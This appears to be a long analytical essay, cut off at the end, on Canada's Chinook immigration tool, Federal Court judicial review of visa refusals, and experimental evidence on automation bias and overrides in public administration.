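Abigail Ocran's case could have settled whether visa officers may use the Chinook spreadsheet. The government filed Andie Daponte's affidavit about Chinook in July 2021, although the immigration minister's court documents called it "unrelated to the substantive merits" of refusing Ocran a study permit. Ocran's lawyer asked the judge to disregard the affidavit, as Balakrishnan reported. In *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, Christian (2022) describes Ocran as the department's test case for getting a court to approve Chinook, and says that approval "never came".

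There was an earlier opportunity in a case called *Zahra*. An access-to-information request published as IJF's *A-2021-70080* (2022) mentions another Daponte affidavit, filed in that case around April 2021. *Zahra* is probably the case that Ziaie Moayyed told Balakrishnan had ended in a settlement.

In February 2022 Justice Andrew Little of the Federal Court dismissed Ocran's application. According to Christian, Little held that she had to show that she had $58,000, the estimated cost of her whole two-year programme, although the department's guidelines ask students to prove funds for the first year only and to show that later funding is probable. The spreadsheet the officer used no longer existed. According to the immigration lawyer Pushkar Prehar, Little did not decide whether its absence made the court's record incomplete (*Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making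 tools*).

### What the court reviews

An applicant needs the Federal Court's permission, called leave, before a judge will review a visa refusal. The judge does not decide whether the applicant deserves a visa. If the applicant wins, the case goes back to a different officer, who may refuse the visa again.

An applicant must mainly show that the refusal was unreasonable under the framework that the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *Vavilov* (2019). Justice Shirzad Ahmed summarised that framework in *Raja*, a Federal Court work-permit case (2023). The officer's reasoning must hold together, fit the facts and the law, and be clear enough for the judge to follow. The applicant has to point to a flaw that is central to the decision, and the judge should not reweigh the evidence. Two officers can therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions on the same file.

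The judge considers procedural fairness separately and does not defer to the officer's view of it. The judge asks whether the process was fair in all the circumstances, for example whether the applicant had a real chance to be heard.

Applicants have also argued that Chinook "fetters" officers' discretion. An officer fetters her discretion if the law lets her judge a case on its facts but she treats something else, such as a guideline or an instruction, as settling it. If Chinook flags a file as high-risk, the officer may treat the flag as a reason to check the bank statements more closely. But if she believes that the flag obliges her to refuse, she has fettered her discretion, even if the file contains good grounds for refusal.

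### Haghshenas and Raja: objections to the tool

The court first ruled on a challenge to Chinook in March 2023. An officer had refused a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, because of faults in his business plan. Haghshenas argued that the decision came from Chinook, which he described as artificial intelligence, and questioned whether the software was reliable.

Justice Henry Brown accepted that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence" but thought this irrelevant. An officer had made the decision, and the court would review it for reasonableness and fairness whatever software the officer had used. Brown wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance."

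The court in *Haghshenas* had very little evidence about Chinook. Prehar notes that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked and that the government had not rebutted the applicant's description of it. Tao, who has the applicant's court record, writes that the officer's decision did not mention Chinook, so it is uncertain whether the officer used it. IRCC also says that Chinook contains no AI. Brown may therefore have been wrong about the software, but under his approach this made no difference. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, still calls the ruling the leading authority.

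Afzal Raja had owned a restaurant in Iran for 30 years and wanted to open one in Georgina, Ontario. The officer doubted his sales forecasts, noted that he had no premises yet, and was not satisfied that he would leave Canada. Raja argued that Chinook let officers get through applications in "a fraction of the time" and that his had not been properly assessed. Justice Ahmed dismissed the case in May 2023 because Raja had no evidence that Chinook had affected his own application. The judge added that the tool is not intended to assess evidence or make decisions. A tool's purpose is weak evidence of its effects, but Raja had offered no evidence to the contrary.

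The officer wrongly said in the refusal that the company's papers did not list Raja as a director. Ahmed considered this a minor error because the officer had other grounds for refusing. An officer who relied on a summary could easily have made that mistake, but so could one who skimmed the original papers. Raja had no record showing which had happened.

Other applicants lost in much the same way. Tao counts nine such cases, beginning with *Haghshenas*, and says that one lawyer brought most of them with largely identical arguments. In *Jamali* (2023), one of the nine, Justice Little described the claims about a lack of human input as speculative. Because these cases relied on nearly the same argument with hardly any evidence, they do not show how the court would treat a well-documented challenge.

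Settlements also affect which cases reach a judge. Prehar says the government settled many challenges to Chinook, and believes it chose to fight *Haghshenas* as a test case. If so, published rulings probably over-represent cases the government expected to win.

### Safarian and Khosravi: objections to the reasons

Ten days after *Raja*, Farshid Safarian won a case in which Chinook had apparently supplied much of the wording of the refusal. Safarian, an industrial engineer from Iran, wanted to take an MBA in Canada. The officer objected that his earlier studies were in another field, that he had held the same job for seven years, and that his employer's letter promised a promotion without mentioning a raise.

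In *Safarian* (Federal Court, 2023), Justice Sébastien Grammond wrote that the officer's notes consisted largely of stock sentences that "appear to be generated by the Chinook software". He accepted stock sentences as long as a judge could be satisfied that the officer had thought about the particular applicant. He found the officer's reasons "devoid of logic", since people often take an MBA after working in another field. The objection about the seven years amounted to asking "why study further if you already have a job".

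At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a better reason for the refusal. The duties in the employer's letter matched Safarian's current duties almost word for word, so the MBA might not lead to a different job. Grammond refused to consider this because the officer had not written it down and the letter was ambiguous. The rule protects applicants against explanations that the government thinks up afterwards, but not against those an officer thinks of in time to include in the decision.

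The following week Grammond decided *Khosravi*, also at the Federal Court (2023). Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to work in tourism and planned to build a resort hotel on her family's land in northern Iran. She wanted a one-year diploma in hotel management first. The officer used three stock sentences: her earlier studies were at a higher level, the course seemed redundant, and it cost too much. Grammond thought the officer had apparently picked out a few facts and ticked the boxes that matched them, and had overlooked her plan to build the hotel.

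Khosravi's file recorded that the officer had used Chinook. Grammond wrote that he did not know whether the tool had caused the failings, and did not need to know. Officers had to consider the whole application whether or not they used a tool, and if a tool gave them a "truncated vision" of it, the decision might well be unreasonable.

Both applicants won without proving anything about the software. They compared what they had submitted with what the officer had written, and both were in the record.

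### Mehrara: a win on the reasons and a loss on the tool

The most thorough challenge to Chinook was *Mehrara*, which the Federal Court (2024) decided that October. Fatemah Mehrara, a chemical engineer, had run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it. She wanted to take a master's in management and start again. The officer saw no "logical progression" in this plan and thought her ties to Iran were too weak because her son would come with her, although her husband would stay behind.

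Justice Michael Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why she rejected Mehrara's detailed account of her plans, or why travelling with one family member and leaving another at home made a return less likely.

Mehrara's lawyer, Ziaie Moayyed, had also challenged the use of Chinook, with an affidavit from Tao that was 1,105 pages long including exhibits. Battista admitted the affidavit but gave no weight to its many legal arguments. He called the claim of fettered discretion speculative. The claim relied on the officer's failure to produce training manuals, the similarity between her affidavit and another officer's, and an estimate that she had spent little time on the file. The government disputed the estimate, and Mehrara's side had not tested the assumptions behind it.

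Courts presume that an official has considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. Battista declined Mehrara's request to drop this presumption for files processed with Chinook. He thought the burden should not be heavy for important evidence, because the reasons for the decision will show whether the officer dealt with it.

Battista also had to decide whether the record was incomplete without three kinds of Chinook material:

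- **Working notes.** He compared these to reminders that the final reasons replace. An officer's passing thoughts were barely relevant, and review would become unworkable if courts had to examine them.
- **Risk indicators.** The official file read "N/A", and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were. The entry in the file is the better evidence, since an officer can react to a label without knowing where it came from.
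- **Spreadsheets.** He found that these only arranged information that was also in the official system, apart from the working notes.

He concluded that the missing material did not matter in this case, but warned that it might in others, particularly where an officer had seen risk indicators. He wrote that the department's systematic daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". He added that requiring officials to justify their use of public power means little if nobody has a basic understanding of how they use it.

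Later rulings have followed both patterns. Four weeks after *Mehrara*, in *Nezhad*, Justice Alan Diner of the Federal Court (2024) set aside a refusal that again seemed to consist largely of Chinook's stock sentences. The officer had written that Parvaneh Shirazi Nezhad had no significant family ties outside Canada, although her parents and siblings all lived in Iran.

Two other applicants lost, according to Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI*. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), the applicant argued that an officer had refused her whole family so quickly and in such similar words that he must have left the decision to Chinook. The court replied that the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more troubling. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook, and the court added that an applicant would need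 "clear evidence" that the tool had made a decision unfair or unreasonable.

### The missing link

Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, conclude from these cases that an applicant must connect the tool to a concrete error, such as overlooked evidence. The difficulty this creates can be set out in four steps:

1. To win on the tool, an applicant must show that it led to an error in their own case.
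2. The best evidence would be a record of what the officer saw on the screen and did with it.
3. IRCC deletes some of that record, withholds some, and never creates the rest.
4. An applicant will therefore usually lose on the tool, even if it did cause the refusal.

The third step is well documented. Tao reports that IRCC blacks out triage details when applicants request their files. This adds to the daily deletion and the lack of any log of the documents an officer opened. IRCC notes that an officer used Chinook but does not tell individual applicants which other tools it applied to them.

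An applicant can demand missing documents by filing a motion under Rule 17 of the immigration rules. Mehrara's side did not file one because there was nothing left to produce. Battista considered the request anyway but ruled that information about Chinook was irrelevant because the officer's error had no connection to Chinook. An applicant must therefore connect an error to Chinook before getting the records needed to find that connection.

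The second step is open to challenge. In *Khosravi* the reasons alone showed that the officer had missed the point of the application, and in *Mehrara* the lawyers could cross-examine the officer. Applicants who can win on the reasons also don't need to succeed in challenging the tool. The argument therefore applies to people whose refusals read sensibly, and does not show that the court leaves applicants in general without a remedy.

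### Can good reasons hide a bad process?

The court's approach has advantages. Safarian did not need an expert on Excel, and Grammond decided the case in eight paragraphs. The approach also works for any software, because an officer who ignores a study plan loses in court whether the cause was Chinook, fatigue or a heavy caseload. If judges instead set aside every decision that involved a tool, they would overturn careful refusals along with careless ones.

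The weakness is that adequate reasons are easy to write. Grammond said that the officer who refused Khosravi could have explained the objection "perhaps in one sentence". Suppose the officer had written that Khosravi already had an MBA and had not shown what a hotel diploma would add to it. A judge who may not reweigh the evidence might well have let that stand. The officer could have written the same sentence whether she had read the whole file or had already decided to refuse because of a poor summary. Software that tailored its wording to each file would make refusals based on poor summaries harder to spot, because stock wording had made the judges suspicious.

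Officials have always been able to hide their motives, as defenders can fairly answer. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on *Mehrara* from the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, connects the ruling to an older rule that shields officials' deliberations unless there is some reason to suspect unlawfulness. But an officer's private prejudice leaves no record to keep, while Chinook does create a record of what the officer saw, which IRCC deletes the same day. IRCC cites privacy and the work of redacting spreadsheets before release, which are reasons to restrict access to the spreadsheets but hardly require deleting them so soon.

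The court has been stricter about how lawyers prepare their documents. In *Hussein* (2025), as Karas recounts, a lawyer cited non-existent cases that an AI research tool had produced, and did not disclose the tool despite repeated questions from the court. Associate Judge Catharine Moore held that lawyers must check the output of generative AI and disclose its use where the court requires it. The comparison with Chinook is imperfect, since Chinook is a spreadsheet and judges have to rely on lawyers' citations, but the court did treat the lawyer's process as relevant.

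Administrative Law Matters concludes that judicial review is a poor way to learn about government software, and recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the law. These requests also have limits. Tao told Balakrishnan that the notes he obtained used to run to several pages and had become scarcer. No request can recover a deleted spreadsheet. Even a complete record would show what the officer saw but not what she would have decided without it.

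Battista left applicants a narrower argument. He wrote that if an applicant asks for relevant records under Rule 17 and the department has none, the judge should consider their absence when deciding whether the refusal was justified. Someone with a risk indicator on file would be best placed to make this argument, because the department would have to defend the refusal after deleting the spreadsheet on which the officer had seen the indicator.

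## Do officials follow a tool's advice, and are decisions better or worse for it?

Experiments give better evidence than court files of what an official would have decided without a tool, because researchers can give similar cases to people with and without its advice and compare their decisions. Most experiments measure how often people follow the advice, and some also check whether their decisions are correct. Neither measure fully answers the question about agency, because an official who copies a correct score may have no reasons to give the applicant, and one who keeps her freedom by ignoring the score may get the case wrong.

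### A prediction about a teacher

In several Dutch experiments conducted before 2025, researchers asked people to judge teachers and gave them a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to machines in particular, participants should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

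They did not in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits a belief or stereotype one already holds. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

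A third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suggested that the childcare benefits scandal, which came shortly before the experiment, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

The Dutch test of automation bias measures only whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, so someone who defers equally to both counts as unbiased. The participants also had no queue of further cases and no supervisor. The second experiment shows a risk in leaving people free to depart from advice. An official with full discretion may question a low score for one teacher but, because of a stereotype, accept a low score for another, who is worse off as a result.

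### Answering before the advice arrives

Military research has found automation bias among the general public and less of it among trained people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a 2022 survey to test 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little background relied on it too much, and that overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

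In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

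Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, and members of the public in 9.0 per cent. Those trials include ones where the advice was right. A statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice predicted rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, the cadets in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. The cadets were therefore hardly better than the public at accepting correct advice, although they were better at resisting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is right, but acknowledge that some participants may just have been confident in their first answer.

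Training may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but the study does not establish this. The cadets came from one American academy, while the members of the public came from nine countries and took part three years earlier. The cadets had also identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the public. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice results and AI background, but neither of these predicted who would follow wrong advice, so something else about the cadets could be responsible.

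Participants in the experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. By contrast, Polish job-centre clerks saw the computer's proposed profile without first having to write down their own, and visa officers may see a risk flag before opening the file. Committing first gives people a judgment of their own to compare with the tool's, but it may also make them less willing to change their minds. Because no participants saw the advice first, the results cannot show how large either effect is.

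### When a chatbot suggests the answer

Language models give officials advice in sentences that read like an explanation, where an older tool would have shown a number. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that this fluency makes the advice seem more credible. It also cites a 2010 review covering aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey found that people under heavy mental load were especially likely to skip checking automated advice.

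A newer experiment tested how chatbot suggestions affected the accuracy of caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The researchers wrote 770 difficult multiple-choice questions of the kind that clients might ask, and experts checked the answers. Caseworkers who saw no suggestions got 49 per cent right. The others saw suggestions whose overall accuracy the researchers had set at different levels, from 53 to 100 per cent. Caseworkers did better as the suggestions became more accurate. When the suggestions were at least 96 per cent accurate, caseworkers got about 76 per cent right, 27 percentage points more than those who saw none.

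This is a large improvement, but caseworkers would have scored at least 96 per cent if they had copied all of those suggestions. They must have rejected or overlooked roughly one correct suggestion in five. Relying too little on a very accurate chatbot therefore lowered their scores more than relying on it too much. An official who checks everything will always lose some of the benefit of a good tool, but may catch a bad answer.

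Nava, which built a chatbot for caseworkers, describes a randomised trial with 125 of them (apparently the same experiment) and a 14-week pilot. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, the chatbot improved accuracy by 40 per cent on average, with the largest gains in the most difficult scenarios. This is presumably a relative increase, from 49 per cent to about 69. Caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less as the pilot went on, so an experiment in which suggestions appear automatically may overstate how much a tool helps when caseworkers have to choose to open it.

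Nava's chatbot cites its sources, so a caseworker can check a rule and show it to a client. Accuracy scores do not measure whether caseworkers did so. The caseworkers advised clients and did not decide claims. A wrong answer from them could cause someone to lose a benefit, but an agency official would still have to decide the application.

Language models help with some office tasks more than others. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), at the Central Bank of Ireland, measured participants' baseline performance and then tested generative AI in a public-sector setting. They found mixed evidence that it helped with understanding documents and analysing data.

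An official who works from a summary sees only part of the file, whereas the caseworkers in Los Angeles could read the whole quiz question. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* reports that an AI transcription tool in Britain summarised more than 150,000 probation meetings between October 2025 and February 2026 and saved over 25,000 hours of staff time. Probation officers may well spend the time saved, about ten minutes a meeting, on better supervision, but it isn't evidence of whether the summaries changed their decisions.

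### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded to wrong risk scores. The wrong scores came from a software fault; researchers could not ethically have shown staff false scores on purpose.

A call worker there hears an allegation of abuse or neglect and decides whether the agency should investigate. The county introduced its tool in August 2016. It uses two statistical models trained on past cases. One predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and the other predicts whether somebody will report the child again. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest that either model gives any child in the case. If the removal model gives a score of 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker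 needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so a family's past contact with the agency could be left out of the calculation. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding calls that the agency was legally required to investigate.

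The tool changed which referrals workers investigated, although the share they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent. Among cases whose recalculated scores were high enough for the mandatory label, that share rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Yet workers investigated only 66 per cent of the cases that actually carried the label, and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake.

Workers were especially good at finding cases whose scores were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated about the same share of the cases that should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

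Workers corrected scores that were too high much less consistently than scores that were too low. They were less likely to investigate a case with an inflated score only when the score was in the top range. A plausible reason is that missing an abused child is a far worse mistake than making an unnecessary visit. But an unnecessary visit still harms the family, and having to get a supervisor's approval made it harder for a worker to prevent one.

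De-Arteaga and colleagues did not show that workers noticed the errors. Workers who relied on the call and the family's records, and gave the score little weight, would have produced the same pattern. Some recalculated scores also differed because the records had since changed, for instance about which adult was the alleged perpetrator. Which explanation is right matters little for agency, because workers who spotted an error and workers who gave the score little weight both used their own judgment. They could do so because they had the call and the original records.

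The study gives some evidence that their judgment was good. After investigating families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the rest. But the same agency decides whether to open a case, based partly on the same history, so an opened case is not independent proof that a child was in danger.

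### A randomised trial in Colorado

Later work supports the main finding from Allegheny County and adds better evidence about children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial of a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They had only minutes for each family and could visit about 30 per cent. The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of being removed from home within two years. Its model, trained on about 500,000 past records, based the score mostly on the family's history with child protection and did not use the new allegation.

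The trial's design assigned half of the households at random to a control group, for which the tool showed no score. Households stayed in the same group if they were reported again. For the other households, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the scores after someone read the allegation aloud. Workers did not have to consult the tool and faced no penalty for ignoring it. Their notes show that they used it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

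Grimon and Mills then counted the children's hospital visits, which child-protection staff do not control. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose team could see a score, a barely significant difference (p = 0.046). These children also had 21 per cent fewer injury admissions, 13 or 14 for every 100 children compared with about 17, but this difference was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.068).

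The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance but not the index that combines them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, though the weakest was only marginally significant. A malfunction provided a useful check, because workers tried but failed to see the score for 11 per cent of the children assigned to the tool, and these children did no better than the control group. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

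The evidence that the tool reduced disparities is weaker. Without the tool, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had more of the hospital visits associated with harm. The estimates suggest that the tool cut these gaps by 50 to 80 per cent, but they are too imprecise to rule out the possibility that it had no effect. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result, but Grimon and Mills traced it to a problem with a command in their statistical software and corrected it.

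Investigations of Black children changed more visibly. In the control group, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the two rates were about the same. The exact figure is very uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

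Workers did not get these results by following the score, since they investigated no more families than before and no more of those with high scores. Many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit would have added little. The discussion notes suggest that the tool prompted teams to talk more about information it did not contain, such as who lived in the home and what had changed. The tool condensed the history into a number, which may have given teams more time to think about the new allegation.

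The score was also partly opaque. Workers knew what kinds of information went into it but got no explanation of why a child scored 17. The full list of possible inputs was public, but an agreement with the county kept the final model's selection secret. Decisions apparently improved anyway, which is some evidence that officials can use a tool well without understanding every output, at least if they know what it leaves out and can look up the rest.

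Families gained no comparable ability to understand or contest decisions. Many families the agency chose not to visit never learned that they had been reported, and better hospital results did not give parents a way to dispute a score. The trial measured children's health and the agency's decisions, so it cannot show whether an investigated parent would have received a good explanation.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the highest-scoring children, and concluded that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This comparison depends on modelling because the law and practical constraints ruled out a direct test.

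### When judges override

The economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant before trial. Most judges did worse than the algorithm in the cases where they overrode it. A minority did better, apparently because they used relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking details than the other judges did.

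Grimon and Mills cite this work both for questionable overrides and for experts who partly correct an algorithm's bias. Both readings are fair, because all the judges had the same freedom to override and used it with very different results. An average for a whole court or agency can therefore be misleading. An agency that abolished overrides because most were bad would also lose the good ones.

Overrides can also increase inequality. A 2019 study by Alex Albright, described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the racial gap in detention widened after Kentucky introduced a risk score for bail decisions. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no difference by race or neighbourhood poverty that would have worsened existing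 disparities.

Bail decisions are an imperfect guide to administrative ones. A judge is independent of the agency that supplies the score, decides in public and can hear from the defendant's lawyer. The main legal question, whether the defendant will miss court or commit another offence, is usually close to what the algorithm predicts. A child-protection team must also consider the law's definition of abuse, recent visits and the limited number of investigators. A worker who overrides the score may be answering a different question, so she is not necessarily making a mistake.

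### Why the results differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a plane's instruments, where somebody could in principle establish the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where everyone makes mistakes and people lose faith in a program after seeing it fail.

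Public administration involves both kinds of task. Officials can check the manual to see whether a rule entitles someone to Medicaid, but they cannot look up whether a visitor will go home. This difference may help explain some of the conflicting results, but not all of them. Experts could verify the answers to the Los Angeles questions, yet caseworkers still did not follow many correct suggestions.

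Giving officials access to information other than the score probably matters more than telling them to use their judgment. Call workers in Allegheny County could open the records behind the score, and the Colorado teams heard the allegation before anyone looked up the score. The Dutch civil servants who reviewed flagged childcare claims did not know why a score was high, so telling them to use their judgment would not have given them anything to compare the score with.

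When overrides are limited, using one now also means it is unavailable for a later case. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this choice. In its model, a caseworker should use an override only if the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving it. Suppose she has one override left and two cases to decide. In half of all cases the standard recommendation is best, and in the other half an override would gain 10 points of welfare on average (the points and the average are invented). Saving the override is then worth 5 points. If overriding in the first case would gain only 4, she should accept the recommendation even though she knows it is wrong.

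The model fits some of what caseworkers did in homelessness services in St. Louis. When places opened up in one kind of housing, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards it. But the researchers inferred the standard recommendation from past decisions, and no software showed it to the caseworkers. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, which staffing and intake schedules might explain.

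How difficult it is to override a tool may also explain why the two child-protection tools had different effects on whom workers investigated. Decisions moved closer to the scores in Allegheny County, where workers needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a very high score, but not in Colorado, which had no such requirement. The counties differed in other ways, including the Colorado teams' practice of deciding as a group. Still, the Polish clerks' reluctance to override their tool fits the same explanation.

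A heavy workload makes it harder for officials to depart from a tool's advice, because checking a record takes time from the next case. It can also make the tool more useful. In Colorado, the gains were concentrated in complicated reports, where a summary of the family's history presumably saved the most effort. Whether time pressure leads officials to rely too much on a tool depends partly on how they use the time the tool saves.

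High stakes do not guarantee that officials will use a tool carefully. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, but the stakes may differ for officials and the people affected. A call worker who fails to investigate may be responsible for a child's death, while a visa officer who wrongly refuses a visitor is unlikely to hear of the consequences, however serious they are for the family.

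Experience may be the hardest of these conditions to preserve. The Allegheny workers had learned to read the records before the county introduced the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired afterwards would catch the same errors. The Colorado trial lasted 17 months, and its workers also knew how to decide without a score. Neither study could test officials who had never worked without a tool.

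## Why is a tool's influence hard to measure?

An official decides each case once, either with the tool or without it. To measure the tool's influence, a researcher would also need to know what the official would have decided in the other condition. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses D_i(1) for the decision in case i with the tool's recommendation and D_i(0) for the decision without it. The tool influenced the decision if the two differ, but an agency's files can contain only one of them.

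Researchers therefore estimate averages over many cases, but averages can hide changes in individual decisions. If a tool turns ten approvals into refusals and ten refusals into approvals, the refusal rate stays the same even though twenty people get a different answer.

### What a 4 per cent override rate can mean

Agencies often cite overrides as evidence that officials think for themselves, and critics cite the rarity of overrides as evidence that officials don't. Both arguments leave out how often officials would have agreed with the tool anyway. As a hypothetical example, two agencies each decide 1,000 cases, and nobody ever moves away from the tool's answer.

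| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the tool | 960 | 960 |
| Decisions that would have matched it unaided | 800 | 950 |
| Disagreements without the tool | 200 | 50 |
| Decisions the tool changed | 160 | 10 |
| Share of disagreements it changed | 80% | 20% |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |

If *a* is the share of decisions that match the tool and *b* is the share that would have matched it unaided, the tool changed (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) of the decisions that would otherwise have differed from it. The override rate is 1 − *a*, so *b* cannot be calculated from it. The Polish clerks, whose override rate stayed below 4 per cent, could therefore have resembled either agency.

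The table's figure of 160 also depends on the assumption that no decisions moved away from the tool's answer. Suppose five in Agency A did, perhaps because an official distrusted it. Then 165 must have moved towards it to reach 960, and the tool changed 170 decisions in all. So 160 is the minimum number of decisions the tool changed.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided whether to release arrested people on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. In about half of the 1,891 cases, the judge saw a recommendation from a risk formula based on criminal record and age. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decisions matched the formula in 69.9 per cent of cases when the judge did not see the recommendation and 75.5 per cent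 when the judge did.

On the same assumption as before, the recommendation changed the judge's decision in 5.6 of every 30.1 disagreements, or about 19 per cent. That share is almost the same as in Agency B, although this judge overrode the formula in about a quarter of cases and Agency B's officials did so in only 4 per cent. The estimate is rough, because the margin of error on the 5.6 points puts the share anywhere from about 6 to 32 per cent.

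The bail rate does not show this. The judge required cash bail in 25.2 per cent of cases without the recommendation and 25.6 per cent with it. The recommendation apparently made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, and these changes nearly cancelled out.

### What gets in the way

An override rate also misses officials who disagree with a tool without overriding it. Some Polish clerks chose different answers to get the profile they wanted, so the records show them agreeing with the software. A researcher who counted every match as deference would overstate the software's influence on them. The recorded score is a poor benchmark because it was partly the clerk's own work. Recovering the original score would require the unemployed person's original answers, and nobody recorded those conversations.

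Some tools don't recommend a decision. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) cover two tools that sort work-permit applications from people already in Canada, using rules that staff wrote. Officers get a spreadsheet with each application's triage result and key facts from the file. According to the user manual, the groups are administrative and don't indicate risk. If an officer refuses someone in the "complex" group whom she would have approved without that label, the tool has influenced her. But it gave her no advice to follow or reject, so the file contains neither an override nor a match.

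Comparing refusal rates between the groups does not help much, because the software grouped the cases by how they differed. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the data, but officials usually know more than the data contain. The Dane County judge, for instance, had a police officer's sworn account of each arrest and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

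A tool built from past decisions will also agree with officials before it has influenced anyone. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that a tool can scan earlier applications to estimate how likely an officer is to approve a similar one. If it does this well, *b* is close to 1 and there are few disagreements for it to change. Agreement is then weak evidence that the decisions are good, since the tool would copy officers' prejudices along with their expertise.

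Retraining makes a tool's influence even harder to separate from officers' own judgment. According to Das and colleagues, a review by Canada's National Research Council endorsed retraining the visitor-visa models every three months. If the new data include decisions that the earlier sorting affected, the model may learn the effects of that sorting as if they were the officers' independent judgment.

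Using a tool also changes officials. An officer who works without it for a day, after ten years of using it, works differently than she would have if the agency had never bought it. She may have learned to look for the same signs the tool uses. Comparing her decisions with and without the tool would miss this influence, because it affects both. Or she may have lost the habit of reading bank statements, which would make her unaided work worse than it used to be and make the tool seem more useful than it is.

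Missing records make a tool's influence harder to measure. IRCC deletes Chinook's spreadsheets daily, and even a note that an officer used Chinook reveals little about how they used it. CIMM, the Canadian House of Commons committee on immigration, describes five modules, several of which an office can adopt without the others. One officer may have read an assistant's summary of the applicant's finances while another used only the notes generator. The committee also cites an internal project list from January 2020 that includes, without details, an active task to let officers "bulk refuse" applications through Chinook. Without a log of decision times, nobody outside the department can check whether officers did this. The committee concluded that Chinook's effect was "hard to judge" without more data.

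Asking officials what swayed them is easy but unreliable. To tell whether a flag affected her, an officer has to compare her decision with the one she would have made without it, D_i(0), which she can only guess at, like everyone else. IRCC trains officers not to let triage results influence them, which gives them a reason to underestimate that influence. An officer who dislikes the software may be tempted to overestimate it. Officials can also forget to report simpler facts, such as whether they consulted the tool. Grimon and Mills suspect that Colorado's child-protection teams sometimes looked up a score and didn't remember to note it.

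### Finding the missing decision

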